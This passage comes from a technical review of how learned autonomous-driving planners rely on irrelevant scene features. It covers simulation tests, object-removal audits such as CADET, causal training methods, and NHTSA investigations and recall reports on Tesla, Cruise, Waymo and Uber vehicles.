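For the four best planners, irrelevant objects caused the smallest losses of any category. The combined score fell by an average of 53.6% when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, by 33.6% when the planner had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 7.2% when it had to slow down for something with a changed appearance. Failing to react to something important was therefore a bigger problem in these tests than reacting to irrelevant objects.

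The same correlation can cause both failures. A planner that relies on cones swerves for harmless cones and drives into an obstacle that has no cones around it. The scores may also understate overreaction, since PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average with irrelevant objects present but still scored well. Needless slowing does little harm in a simulator unless another vehicle is close behind.

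### Removing objects one at a time

A researcher who changes scenes by hand finds only the dependences they thought worth testing. A program can instead remove each object in turn and measure how the plan changes. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) did this with PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes.

They first had to decide how large a change counts. PlanT 2.0 gives slightly different plans if the same objects appear in a different order in its input, though the order means nothing. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these accidental variations and set the thresholds at their 99th percentiles, 2.0 m/s for planned speed and 1.5 m for the average displacement of the path. An object $o$ therefore has the relevance

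$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\Delta p_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

where $\Delta v_o$ and $\Delta p_o$ are the changes in speed and path after its removal. It counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1.

The thresholds guard against false alarms, but they are so high that an object that should not matter could slow the car by 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) without being detected. An object also counts as relevant here if it affects the plan, whether or not it should.

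Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether developers could skip these experiments and instead read the network's attention weights, which control how much information from each object goes into the plan. Developers often present these weights as an explanation of a decision. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the weights identified it in 98.3% of cases. On straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects, they identified only 48.6% of those objects.

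The attention weights also picked out many objects that had little effect on the plan. Even with the strictest setting, when the weights picked out one object on a straight single-lane road, removing it changed the plan by more than the threshold in only 27.9% of cases. The high thresholds probably explain part of this, but the planner also tended to give the most attention to the vehicle ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. An attention map that highlights the car in front is therefore weak evidence that the plan is unaffected by the cabinet beside the road.

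Removing one object at a time can also miss relevant objects. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two oncoming cars approach. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still forces the car to wait, so both seem irrelevant. The paper proposes starting from an empty scene, in which the car turns freely, and measuring what each object changes.

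Adding objects one at a time to an empty scene can miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose two slow cars block both lanes of a road. The car in the adjacent lane would have no effect by itself, but with both present the planner has to slow down. Removing either car from the full scene would reveal its influence, since the planner could then use the free lane. A thorough search would have to try groups of objects, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional object.

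### Influence and physical relevance

Removing an object shows whether the planner depends on it, but the dependence is spurious only if the object should not have mattered. Guo and colleagues built CADET to judge this automatically for planners that represent each detected object as a separate set of numbers.

The audit starts with influence. CADET removes object $i$ from the planner's internal representation, runs the planning stage again and measures the change in the path, $r_i$. Dividing by the largest change in the scene gives a value between 0 and 1:

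$$\tilde I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}.$$

It then estimates whether the object could physically affect the car. This estimate comes from the detected position, speed and type, and makes no use of what the planner learned:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot \omega_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and $\pi_i$ measures how much the object or its predicted movement overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises as the time to collision falls, and is zero for objects not on a collision course. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

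The final score is high when an object has much influence and little physical relevance:

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i).$$

The last factor raises the score if the object's influence varies between environments, such as sunny and rainy weather. Here $\sigma_i$ measures the variation and $\lambda$ sets its weight. CADET flags objects with a score above 0.5. It sets the score to zero if $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6, so it never flags an object that it rates as clearly relevant.

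Researchers cannot tell from real recordings which dependences are spurious, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 artificial scenes and wrote a simple planner with two deliberate faults. The planner braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The table applies the formula to the average values for several kinds of object and leaves out the variation between environments.

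| Object | Influence | Physical relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the lane | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard, all weather | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The vehicle and the mailbox have similar influence, but only the mailbox has a high score. The billboard's average influence is low because it affects the planner in only a third of the scenes. If it has no influence in the other scenes, its influence in sunshine is about 0.75, which is high enough to flag.

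Guo and colleagues compared CADET with three simpler methods. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were spurious influences, recall is the share of spurious influences that a method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
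| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Testing for influence alone also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians for which the planner rightly braked. Testing for physical relevance alone flagged hundreds of trees that did not influence the planner. The test for variation missed the mailboxes because they influenced the planner in every environment. It also flagged pedestrians because the planner was, appropriately, more cautious around them at night.

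The artificial scenes favour CADET to some extent. Their mailboxes and billboards are irrelevant mainly because they stand outside the car's path, which is also mainly what the physical score measures. On a real street, an object outside the path can matter. For example, a careful driver slows beside a parked van because a child might step out from behind it. CADET could give the van a low physical score and flag this caution as spurious.

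The confidence factor can also make CADET flag a real car directly ahead. Suppose the detector is only 30% confident about the car, perhaps because of glare. With a type weight of 1, the car's physical relevance cannot exceed 0.3. If it is also the most influential object in the scene, its score is at least 0.7 and CADET flags it. Guo and colleagues also propose hiding flagged objects from the planner while it drives, which in this case would hide a car that was already hard to detect.

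### A stability test that nobody can fail

To measure whether hiding the flagged objects helps, one might delete irrelevant objects from the scene and check whether the plan changes. Guo and colleagues show that this test is meaningless if the test and the repair use the same rule to decide which objects are irrelevant.

Suppose the repair hides every object with a physical relevance below 0.2, and the test then deletes those same objects. The planner no longer receives them, so deleting them cannot change its input. The two plans are identical and the stability score is exactly 1.00, even if the relevance rule is wrong and the repair has hidden a pedestrian.

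Guo and colleagues therefore added a new irrelevant object, well clear of the car's path, after they fixed the rule. They ran the whole system on the scene with and without the object and compared the plans. The unrepaired planner had a stability of 0.82 on this test. Hiding the objects flagged by CADET raised this to 0.97, and hiding everything of low physical relevance raised it to 0.99.

The second repair has the better stability score, but it hides 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET. A planner that receives almost nothing is very stable, so Guo and colleagues also changed relevant objects, for example by making the vehicle ahead brake, and measured how often the plan changed in the right direction. Hiding the most influential objects raised stability to 0.97 but reduced the share of correct changes from 69% to 17%. Neither CADET nor the physical rule reduced this share in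 the standard version of the test.

### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then applied CADET to SparseDrive, a published camera-based planner, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected objects. On average, the planner responded mainly to the objects it should. Removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by an average of 4.6%, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5% (a ratio of about 9.5 before rounding).

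On average, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8%, as much as an average relevant object did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner does rely on irrelevant objects, but mostly in particular frames.

That comparison is between a maximum and an average. There were about 39 irrelevant objects per frame, and the largest of 39 small, partly accidental effects will be well above their average even if the planner has no particular shortcut. Comparing the largest effects with a noise threshold, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did, would help distinguish the two explanations. It would also help with CADET's flags, because CADET divides by the largest change in the scene, so the object with that change gets an influence of 1 even when all the changes are tiny.

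Hiding the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's stability only from 0.887 to 0.896. This is an upper bound, because real frames have no independent record of which objects are irrelevant and the researchers had to use the flawed version of the test. The open-loop error rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 m. The researchers take this small change as further evidence that open-loop error is insensitive to spurious reliance. A slight increase would also be expected if some of the hidden objects had helped to predict the recorded driver's actions without causing them.

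Two limits of the audit matter for unknown triggering conditions. SparseDrive normally stores information from earlier frames, but the audit reset this memory at every frame, so it did not test whether the same object has more influence after a particular sequence of events. The audit also did not run the planner in closed loop, where a 5% change in the plan might disappear at the next step or grow.

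CADET can also miss a planner's shortcut that depends on many objects. If ten cones together cause a swerve and each contributes a tenth of the effect, removing any one of them barely changes the plan. If any three cones are enough to cause the swerve, removing one of the ten changes nothing. Guo and colleagues suggest testing sets of objects in future work.

Finally, CADET can remove only objects that the detector reports. The ten classes in the nuScenes detection task include cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not signal cabinets. A planner could still respond to a cabinet through the image features it uses for the road or other objects, but the audit could not test this by removing the cabinet.

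### Models that explain their decisions

Some recent planners contain a vision-language model that writes its reasoning before it chooses an action. If the text reliably gave the reasons for the action, engineers could read it to look for spurious ones. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this idea for counterfactual reasoning, in which the model describes how an accident would not have happened without its cause.

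Two versions of each of five open models were trained on accident videos. One version wrote a counterfactual explanation before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed, and the other chose without one. With the explanation, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases where stopping was right, up from 21.7% without it. However, it kept its speed in 45.1% of the cases where that was right, down from 59.3%.

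This could mean that the model had become better at recognising danger or simply that it stopped more often. To find out which, Oh and Lee took the frames before each collision, covered the object that caused the accident, an unrelated object or a patch of background, and counted how often the decision changed. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B were as follows.

| Covered region | Without explanation | With explanation |
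|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Unrelated object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

The background row is a noise threshold, since covering any part of an image is an unusual change. Covering the cause had almost the same effect as covering background, with or without the explanation. Across all the models and training methods, the largest difference in favour of the cause was 3.5 percentage points. People doing the same task changed their decisions most often when the cause was missing.

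The explanations did make the models more cautious, including when there was no danger. In ordinary driving videos without accidents, three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that wrote explanations chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of cases. The versions that didn't write explanations did so in 12% to 25% of cases.

Oh and Lee then inserted text into the ordinary videos to test whether words about hazards caused the extra caution. In the basic version with explanations, text about hazards raised the rate of stopping and slowing from 69% to 72%, while harmless text raised it to 79%, so the model was sensitive to text in the image but not especially to warnings.

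They found a related change in planned paths on nuScenes. A model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned a sideways move of at least half a metre in 1.9% of samples, compared with 6.6% for a model trained without it. In samples where the recorded driver moved sideways that far, the rates were 5.6% and 18.9%. Because most of nuScenes is straight driving, a model that turns less can get a better average open-loop score without any better understanding of the scene.

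The researchers trained these small open models themselves, and a larger driving model might respond more selectively. The method is useful for larger models too, because it tests the decision instead of relying on how convincing the explanation sounds.

### Hazards added to real scenes

Covering or deleting objects tests whether the plan depends on what is already in the scene. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead edited new hazards into real nuScenes images and checked for a safe response. Their 21 types of hazard include pedestrians who suddenly appear, blocked lanes and collapsed road surfaces.

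A vision-language model chose suitable scenes and positions, an image editor inserted the hazard, and another model checked the result. This produced 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. People inspected 168 of the approved edits and accepted 163. The planner received the same navigation command and history for both scenes in a pair, so only the images differed.

The recorded driver's path is no longer a valid reference once there is a hole in the road, so Luo and colleagues marked a region the car should not enter and checked whether the planned path crossed it. They also scored the clearance, giving zero to a path that entered the region, a partial score to one that passed too close, and a full score to one that kept the required distance.

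| Planner | Paths entering the hazard region | Clearance score | Average change of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

Each of the seven planners entered the hazard region in more than 78% of cases. DrivoR did worst, although a planner based on it scored 93.7 on NAVSIM. Impromptu VLA changed its path most, but ST-P3 was slightly safer. Some planners reacted to the hazard by moving in the wrong direction or not far enough. A test that measures only whether the plan changed would count these reactions as successes.

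The absolute rates are harder to interpret than the differences. Fail2Drive included an expert that could solve nearly all its routes, but the main ExceptionDrive results list only the seven learned planners. A hazard that appears within the car's stopping distance may be impossible to avoid, so some failures may not be caused by the planner.

Keeping the history fixed isolates the effect of the new image, but it also makes the situation unusual because the car's past motion still comes from a drive without a hazard. A planner that relies heavily on past motion may therefore continue straight ahead on the first frame but react on the next. The benchmark ends too soon to show this delayed reaction or whether it would come too late.

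Luo and colleagues also tried a remedy for driving agents that choose a general strategy in words. A second model looked for hazards from the list of 21 types and reported them to the agent. The share of acceptable strategies rose from 51.9% to 70.7%, and the share of insufficiently cautious ones fell from 45.5% to 29.2%. A list of known hazards offers less help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

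### Training the dependence away

CausalVAD is designed to prevent spurious correlations during training. Tang and colleagues started with the planner VAD, which represents objects, map elements and the likely movements of other vehicles as separate sets of numbers. They ran a trained VAD over the whole training set, collected these representations, grouped similar ones and averaged each group. The 19 averages stand for typical driving contexts.

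They then trained a new planner with extra modules that use these contexts. For each representation $S$, a module estimates the part that the typical contexts can predict, $C$, and subtracts some of it:

$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - G \odot C.$$

The network learns the values in $G$, which set how much to subtract from each number in the representation. For example, most cars on straight lanes in nuScenes continue straight, so a planner can learn to predict this even when a bus starts to cut in. Subtracting what can be predicted from the straight lane should make the bus's sideways movement more prominent.

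The method assumes that a representation is roughly the sum of a part that reflects real causes and a part that reflects the context. This may not be true, since a pedestrian crossing, for example, is both a context in which pedestrians are common and a good reason to drive carefully. Tang and colleagues call the method an approximation of the adjustment formula and do not claim to prove that it identifies the true causes.

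CausalVAD drives better than VAD-tiny, the model it is built on. On nuScenes, the average error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 m and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. On Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 42.7 to 49.8 and the success rate from 14.2% to 19.4%. The extra modules added only 6 milliseconds to each planning step.

A planner can improve without relying less on spurious features. Comparing its error in turns and on straight sections gives some evidence of such reliance, since straight driving dominates the training data. VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher in turns, while CausalVAD's was 25% higher. The smaller gap could reflect less reliance on spurious features, but it could also reflect a generally better understanding of road layout.

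Tang and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by adding noise to the planner's internal representation of the map. At the highest noise level, error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 m (a factor of 3.2) for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 0.86 m (a factor of 1.6) for CausalVAD. With noise in the representation of other vehicles, the factors were 1.3 for VAD-tiny and 1.2 for CausalVAD. CausalVAD therefore seems to depend less on the exact map features, even allowing for its lower error without noise.

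But noise damages useful information along with misleading information, so a planner that paid too little attention to the map would also do well in this test. And the earlier test with the speed set to zero gave no sign that CausalVAD relies much less on speed.

Tang and colleagues also did not directly test their own example of a planner that slows down at empty intersections. A direct test would compare both planners at the same intersections with the other cars removed, to measure the spurious dependence. It would then add a braking car on a straight road and check whether CausalVAD still responds, in case the training had also removed a useful dependence.

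The 19 contexts also limit what the method can remove. Tang and colleagues set the number by adding the ten nuScenes object classes, the three map element classes and the six movements that the planner predicts for each vehicle. A common context such as a straight lane can easily form its own group, but a grey cabinet beside the road probably cannot.

Simpler remedies change the training examples. Guo and colleagues mention two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose developers sometimes removed the vehicle ahead or hid the car's own state during training to keep the planner from relying on them too heavily. For PlanT 2.0, Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more kinds of obstacle, more varied expert driving and larger safety margins. They had already trained it on examples in which they shifted and rotated the car slightly. This made it less likely to treat a rotated car as a sign of a clear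 road, but at larger angles it still drove on towards oncoming traffic.

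## What vehicles on public roads have shown

An incident on a public road can't be rerun with a traffic cone removed, as a simulated drive can, and often only the manufacturer has the full recording. In the United States, much of the public evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency. It investigates a suspected defect in a preliminary evaluation and, if its concerns remain, in an engineering analysis. If a recall follows, the manufacturer files a public report describing the defect and the remedy, which for automated driving is usually a software update.

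### Unexpected braking

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car slowed sharply on a highway with nothing ahead of it. The investigation eventually covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The braking happened only while a driver assistance system controlled the speed, whether adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can also handle city streets but still requires constant supervision. NHTSA's opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), cites 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers described the braking as random and often repeated within a single drive.

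NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the document that closed the investigation, counts 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions.

Drivers may have avoided collisions because they had time to react. If a Tesla travelling at 70 mph loses 20 mph over three seconds, and a driver one second behind does not react during that time, the gap shrinks from 31 metres to 18. If the Tesla then holds its new speed, the following driver still has two seconds before a collision. The Tesla's driver can give both of them more time by pressing the accelerator. Nobody can do that in a driverless car, so the absence of collisions is weaker evidence that the same fault would be harmless there.

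On 29 June 2026, NHTSA completed the document closing the investigation, and it announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not stopped completely, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

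Many complaints mentioned fast, sunny roads with shadows on them. Shadows could be an irrelevant feature like the cabinet, but these complaints do not show that shadows caused the braking. People use cruise control mainly on fast roads, and sunny roads often have shadows. If shadows appeared in 60% of the complaints and also in 60% of all highway driving with cruise control, they would have made no difference, but NHTSA published neither figure.

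If shadows did trigger the braking, the perception system might have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, or a planner might have learned to slow down for dark patches. NHTSA also noted that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Without radar, the system had no second sensor to check a doubtful detection. A learned function was probably involved, since recognising vehicles in camera images normally relies on one, but NHTSA did not identify the component at fault or state whether Tesla had foreseen the problem.

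Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected braking, and complaints later declined. The updates may well have worked, but part of the decline could reflect fading attention, because NHTSA observed that complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and related press coverage.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since ceased operations according to NHTSA, had a similar problem that did involve collisions. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) identifies the trigger as a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approaching from behind. The company lists three possible causes: a wrong prediction of the follower's path, reduced sensor precision at close range, or a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead that was unrelated to the follower. It does not single one out or state whether any of the functions was learned.

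The third possibility resembles braking for a cabinet. It also suggests that the following vehicle may not always have triggered the braking. NHTSA opened its investigation after three rear-end collisions. A rear-end collision always involves a following vehicle, whatever made the car in front brake, and needless braking on an empty road would not have produced a crash report.

### Where the Tesla investigations stand

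NHTSA's most advanced open investigation of FSD concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

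Tesla had foreseen this kind of trigger and, when it began to remove radar in 2021, added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla later developed an update that it estimated might have affected three of the nine crashes. Glare makes driving harder for any system that relies on cameras, so it could explain these crashes without a spurious correlation, and NHTSA did not report one.

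In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking which visibility conditions the system can recognise, which it cannot, and how quickly it warns the driver. NHTSA also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.9 million cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved running red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), about the system's ability to detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings.

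Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This is some of the strongest field evidence that a particular feature of a scene triggered a failure, because the traffic and the cars differed between incidents. It doesn't identify the cause, which could have been a badly placed signal, a wrong map entry or another lane's green light.

A spurious correlation is also possible. At least some cars in the wider set of red-light crashes appear to have stopped fully, then driven off while the light was still red. Drivers in recorded data often set off at the same time as the cars beside them, so a planner could learn to follow those cars instead of the signal. But some drivers complained that the car had displayed the wrong signal colour, which suggests a perception error in those cases. NHTSA understands that Tesla has taken action at the Joppa intersection,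 but does not describe the action. If Tesla only corrected a map, the same weakness could remain at other intersections.

In 2024, NHTSA also opened a query into whether an earlier Autopilot recall had done enough to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. It concerns how drivers supervise the system more than what triggers the system's errors.

### Cars that stopped on freeways

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 look like more severe versions of phantom braking. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate in Florida at about 9.25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. In Mesa, Arizona, a pickup struck another stationary 2020 Model 3 from behind just after 3 am, again killing the Tesla's driver. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla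 driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched this crash to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Tesla reported clear weather, no unusual road conditions and a speed of 0 mph, and listed the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

Tesla redacted its account of both crashes and the software versions as confidential business information. The remaining facts fit several explanations. The system may have braked for something that was not there and never resumed. It may have stopped the car because the driver had not responded to warnings, as Autopilot can do. The driver may also have taken over shortly before the crash, because manufacturers must report a crash even if such a system was engaged only at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The public record does not show what the trigger was, whether Tesla had foreseen it, or whether a learned function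 was at fault.

These crashes do not directly contradict NHTSA's reasons for closing the phantom braking case. That case covered cars from 2021 and 2022, and the agency relied on those cars having slowed without stopping. If an investigation found that needless braking had stopped the two older cars, NHTSA's 2026 finding of low hazard would be weak evidence about the hazard in those cars.

A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited early accounts that the car was using driver assistance. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, then found that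 the driver had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The same caution applies to the crashes described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026). Tesla reported that Autopilot or FSD was engaged in all three, but this alone does not establish what the system did or why.

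### Errors that depended on the past

Three older cases involve predictions of how another road user would move. They are useful for studying history dependence because such predictions usually depend partly on past observations.

In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. The NTSB also found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

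The trigger was a pedestrian whom the system kept reclassifying, in a place where the designers had not accounted for pedestrians. The classifier was probably learned, but the system was designed to discard the pedestrian's past positions. The NTSB's explanation does not involve a spurious correlation.

The Cruise collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023 had almost the opposite cause, because the system relied on old information for too long. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the error could occur only if the car first perceived both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. The system treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so it braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*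 puts the collision speed at about 10 mph and reports no injuries.

This is the clearest road case of history dependence in these reports. A car that arrived after the bus's front section had disappeared could have received almost the same current image, but it could not have made this particular error because its memory would not have included the front section. A test that reset the system's memory before showing it the slowing bus would have missed the fault.

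Cruise had not foreseen the combination, and it did not say whether the prediction function was learned. The error does not look like a spurious correlation, because the rear of an articulated bus does follow the front. The system relied on that relation but had an outdated assumption about what the front was doing.

Cruise argued that the problem was exceptionally rare, partly because its vehicles encountered such buses daily and had driven over a million miles without a driver. However, the faulty software first appeared on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, so miles driven with earlier versions provide no evidence about how often this fault would occur.

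Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023, triggered by a pickup truck being towed backwards and at an angle. The pickup extended into the next lane, and a driverless Waymo taxi predicted its motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo called such an arrangement exceptionally rare, and the report gives no sign that the company had foreseen it.

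A learned predictor could make this mistake because vehicles in its training data almost always move in the direction they face. That correlation would be spurious for a towed vehicle, whose motion depends on the truck pulling it. But Waymo does not say whether the predictor was learned or what information it used, and a handwritten model of vehicle motion could contain the same assumption.

Waymo also does not attribute the error to past inputs. The two taxis hit the pickup at different times, presumably after different sequences of events, so the unusual arrangement of the vehicles is a more likely trigger than one particular history of inputs. However, both taxis would have observed the pickup at an angle for some time before hitting it.

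### Recent Waymo recalls

The mechanism described in most detail in Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls concerns stopped school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some taxis stopped or slowed for the bus but then drove on too early. A feature made the taxis move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, the system sometimes treated the waiting taxi as blocking the bus.

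The feature had existed before the update without causing this behaviour, so testing it with the old prediction method would have provided little assurance about how it would work with the new one. Waymo noticed an increase in such events in October 2025, weeks after releasing the update widely, so it had evidently not foreseen the problem. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The report does not state whether the new prediction method was learned. Its explanation requires a wrong prediction and a badly chosen priority, but no spurious correlation.

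Waymo taxis entered freeway construction zones in two different ways in spring 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which taxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the taxis respond to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

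Waymo knew construction zones were a general hazard, certainly after April, but its measures did not prevent the failures in May. A new hazardous scenario can therefore fall under a familiar entry in a test catalogue. Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Some planners in the Fail2Drive simulations relied too heavily on cones or warning signs. Similar reliance could explain a failure to recognise a real construction zone, but other explanations are possible, and Waymo does not identify a learned function as the cause. A taxi that recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard would need a different fix.

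A taxi can also recognise a danger and respond badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied taxi that encountered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The taxi detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed down. Waymo had therefore foreseen flooding well enough to build a detector for it, but the response was inadequate, which looks more like an insufficiency of specification than a spurious correlation. The report does not state whether the function that chose the response was learned.

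As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its vehicles off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrows the vehicles' ODD, which can make them safer without correcting the driving function.

Chains and gates across the road had been a problem for longer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024, so the trigger was known by then. The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the barrier, again without stating whether either function was learned.

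### Why incident records rarely establish causes

None of these official documents establishes that a learned driving function relied on a spurious correlation. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because none of the documents describes a test that would have detected one. Manufacturers' recall forms include a field for the cause, but in all seven Waymo and Cruise recall reports it is blank or marked "NR" ("not reported"). The defect descriptions sometimes explain more, but seldom in enough detail to distinguish a poorly trained network from a faulty rule.

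Redactions remove some of the information needed to compare incidents, including software versions. Two cars running different versions may behave the same way for different reasons, since even retraining a network with another random seed can change its weaknesses. Without the versions, outsiders cannot tell whether the two freeway stops could have involved the same fault.

NHTSA can obtain confidential information, but even that may be incomplete. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A harmless-looking trigger is even harder to count, because a company would need some reason to record it.

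An engineer could test whether shadows caused phantom braking by removing them from the recorded camera images and running the original software again. As a control, the engineer could repeat the run with other dark areas removed instead. If the function has memory, the replay would also have to start early enough to recreate its stored state. Outsiders cannot run this test without the recording and the exact software.

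Manufacturers have strong reasons to repair a fault before they fully understand it, since delay could injure someone. But a successful update often changes several things at once. Cruise changed perception, prediction and planning to reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's remote driving feature after updates that, according to Insurance Journal, improved how the feature detects obstacles and blocked cameras and how it responds to moving objects such as gates. If incidents become less frequent after such an update, it is hard to tell which change was responsible or whether the original weakness could still appear under other conditions.

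Cruise came closest to a controlled repetition when it ran extensive simulations after the bus collision. It found that similar incidents were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The collision had depended on the positions of the vehicles, the car's speed and the timing of the bus's braking. Cruise reasonably presented the rarity of such incidents as evidence of low risk, but it also means that a test with the same bus on the same street could easily have missed the fault if the bus had braked a few seconds later.

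## Searching for unknown triggers before release

Cruise and Waymo learned about the slowing bus and the towed pickup from collisions. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for such conditions before release. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that clause 7 covers identifying triggering conditions and clause 11 covers validation in unknown scenarios. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that developers must also evaluate how the system responds to each condition.

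### What experts list

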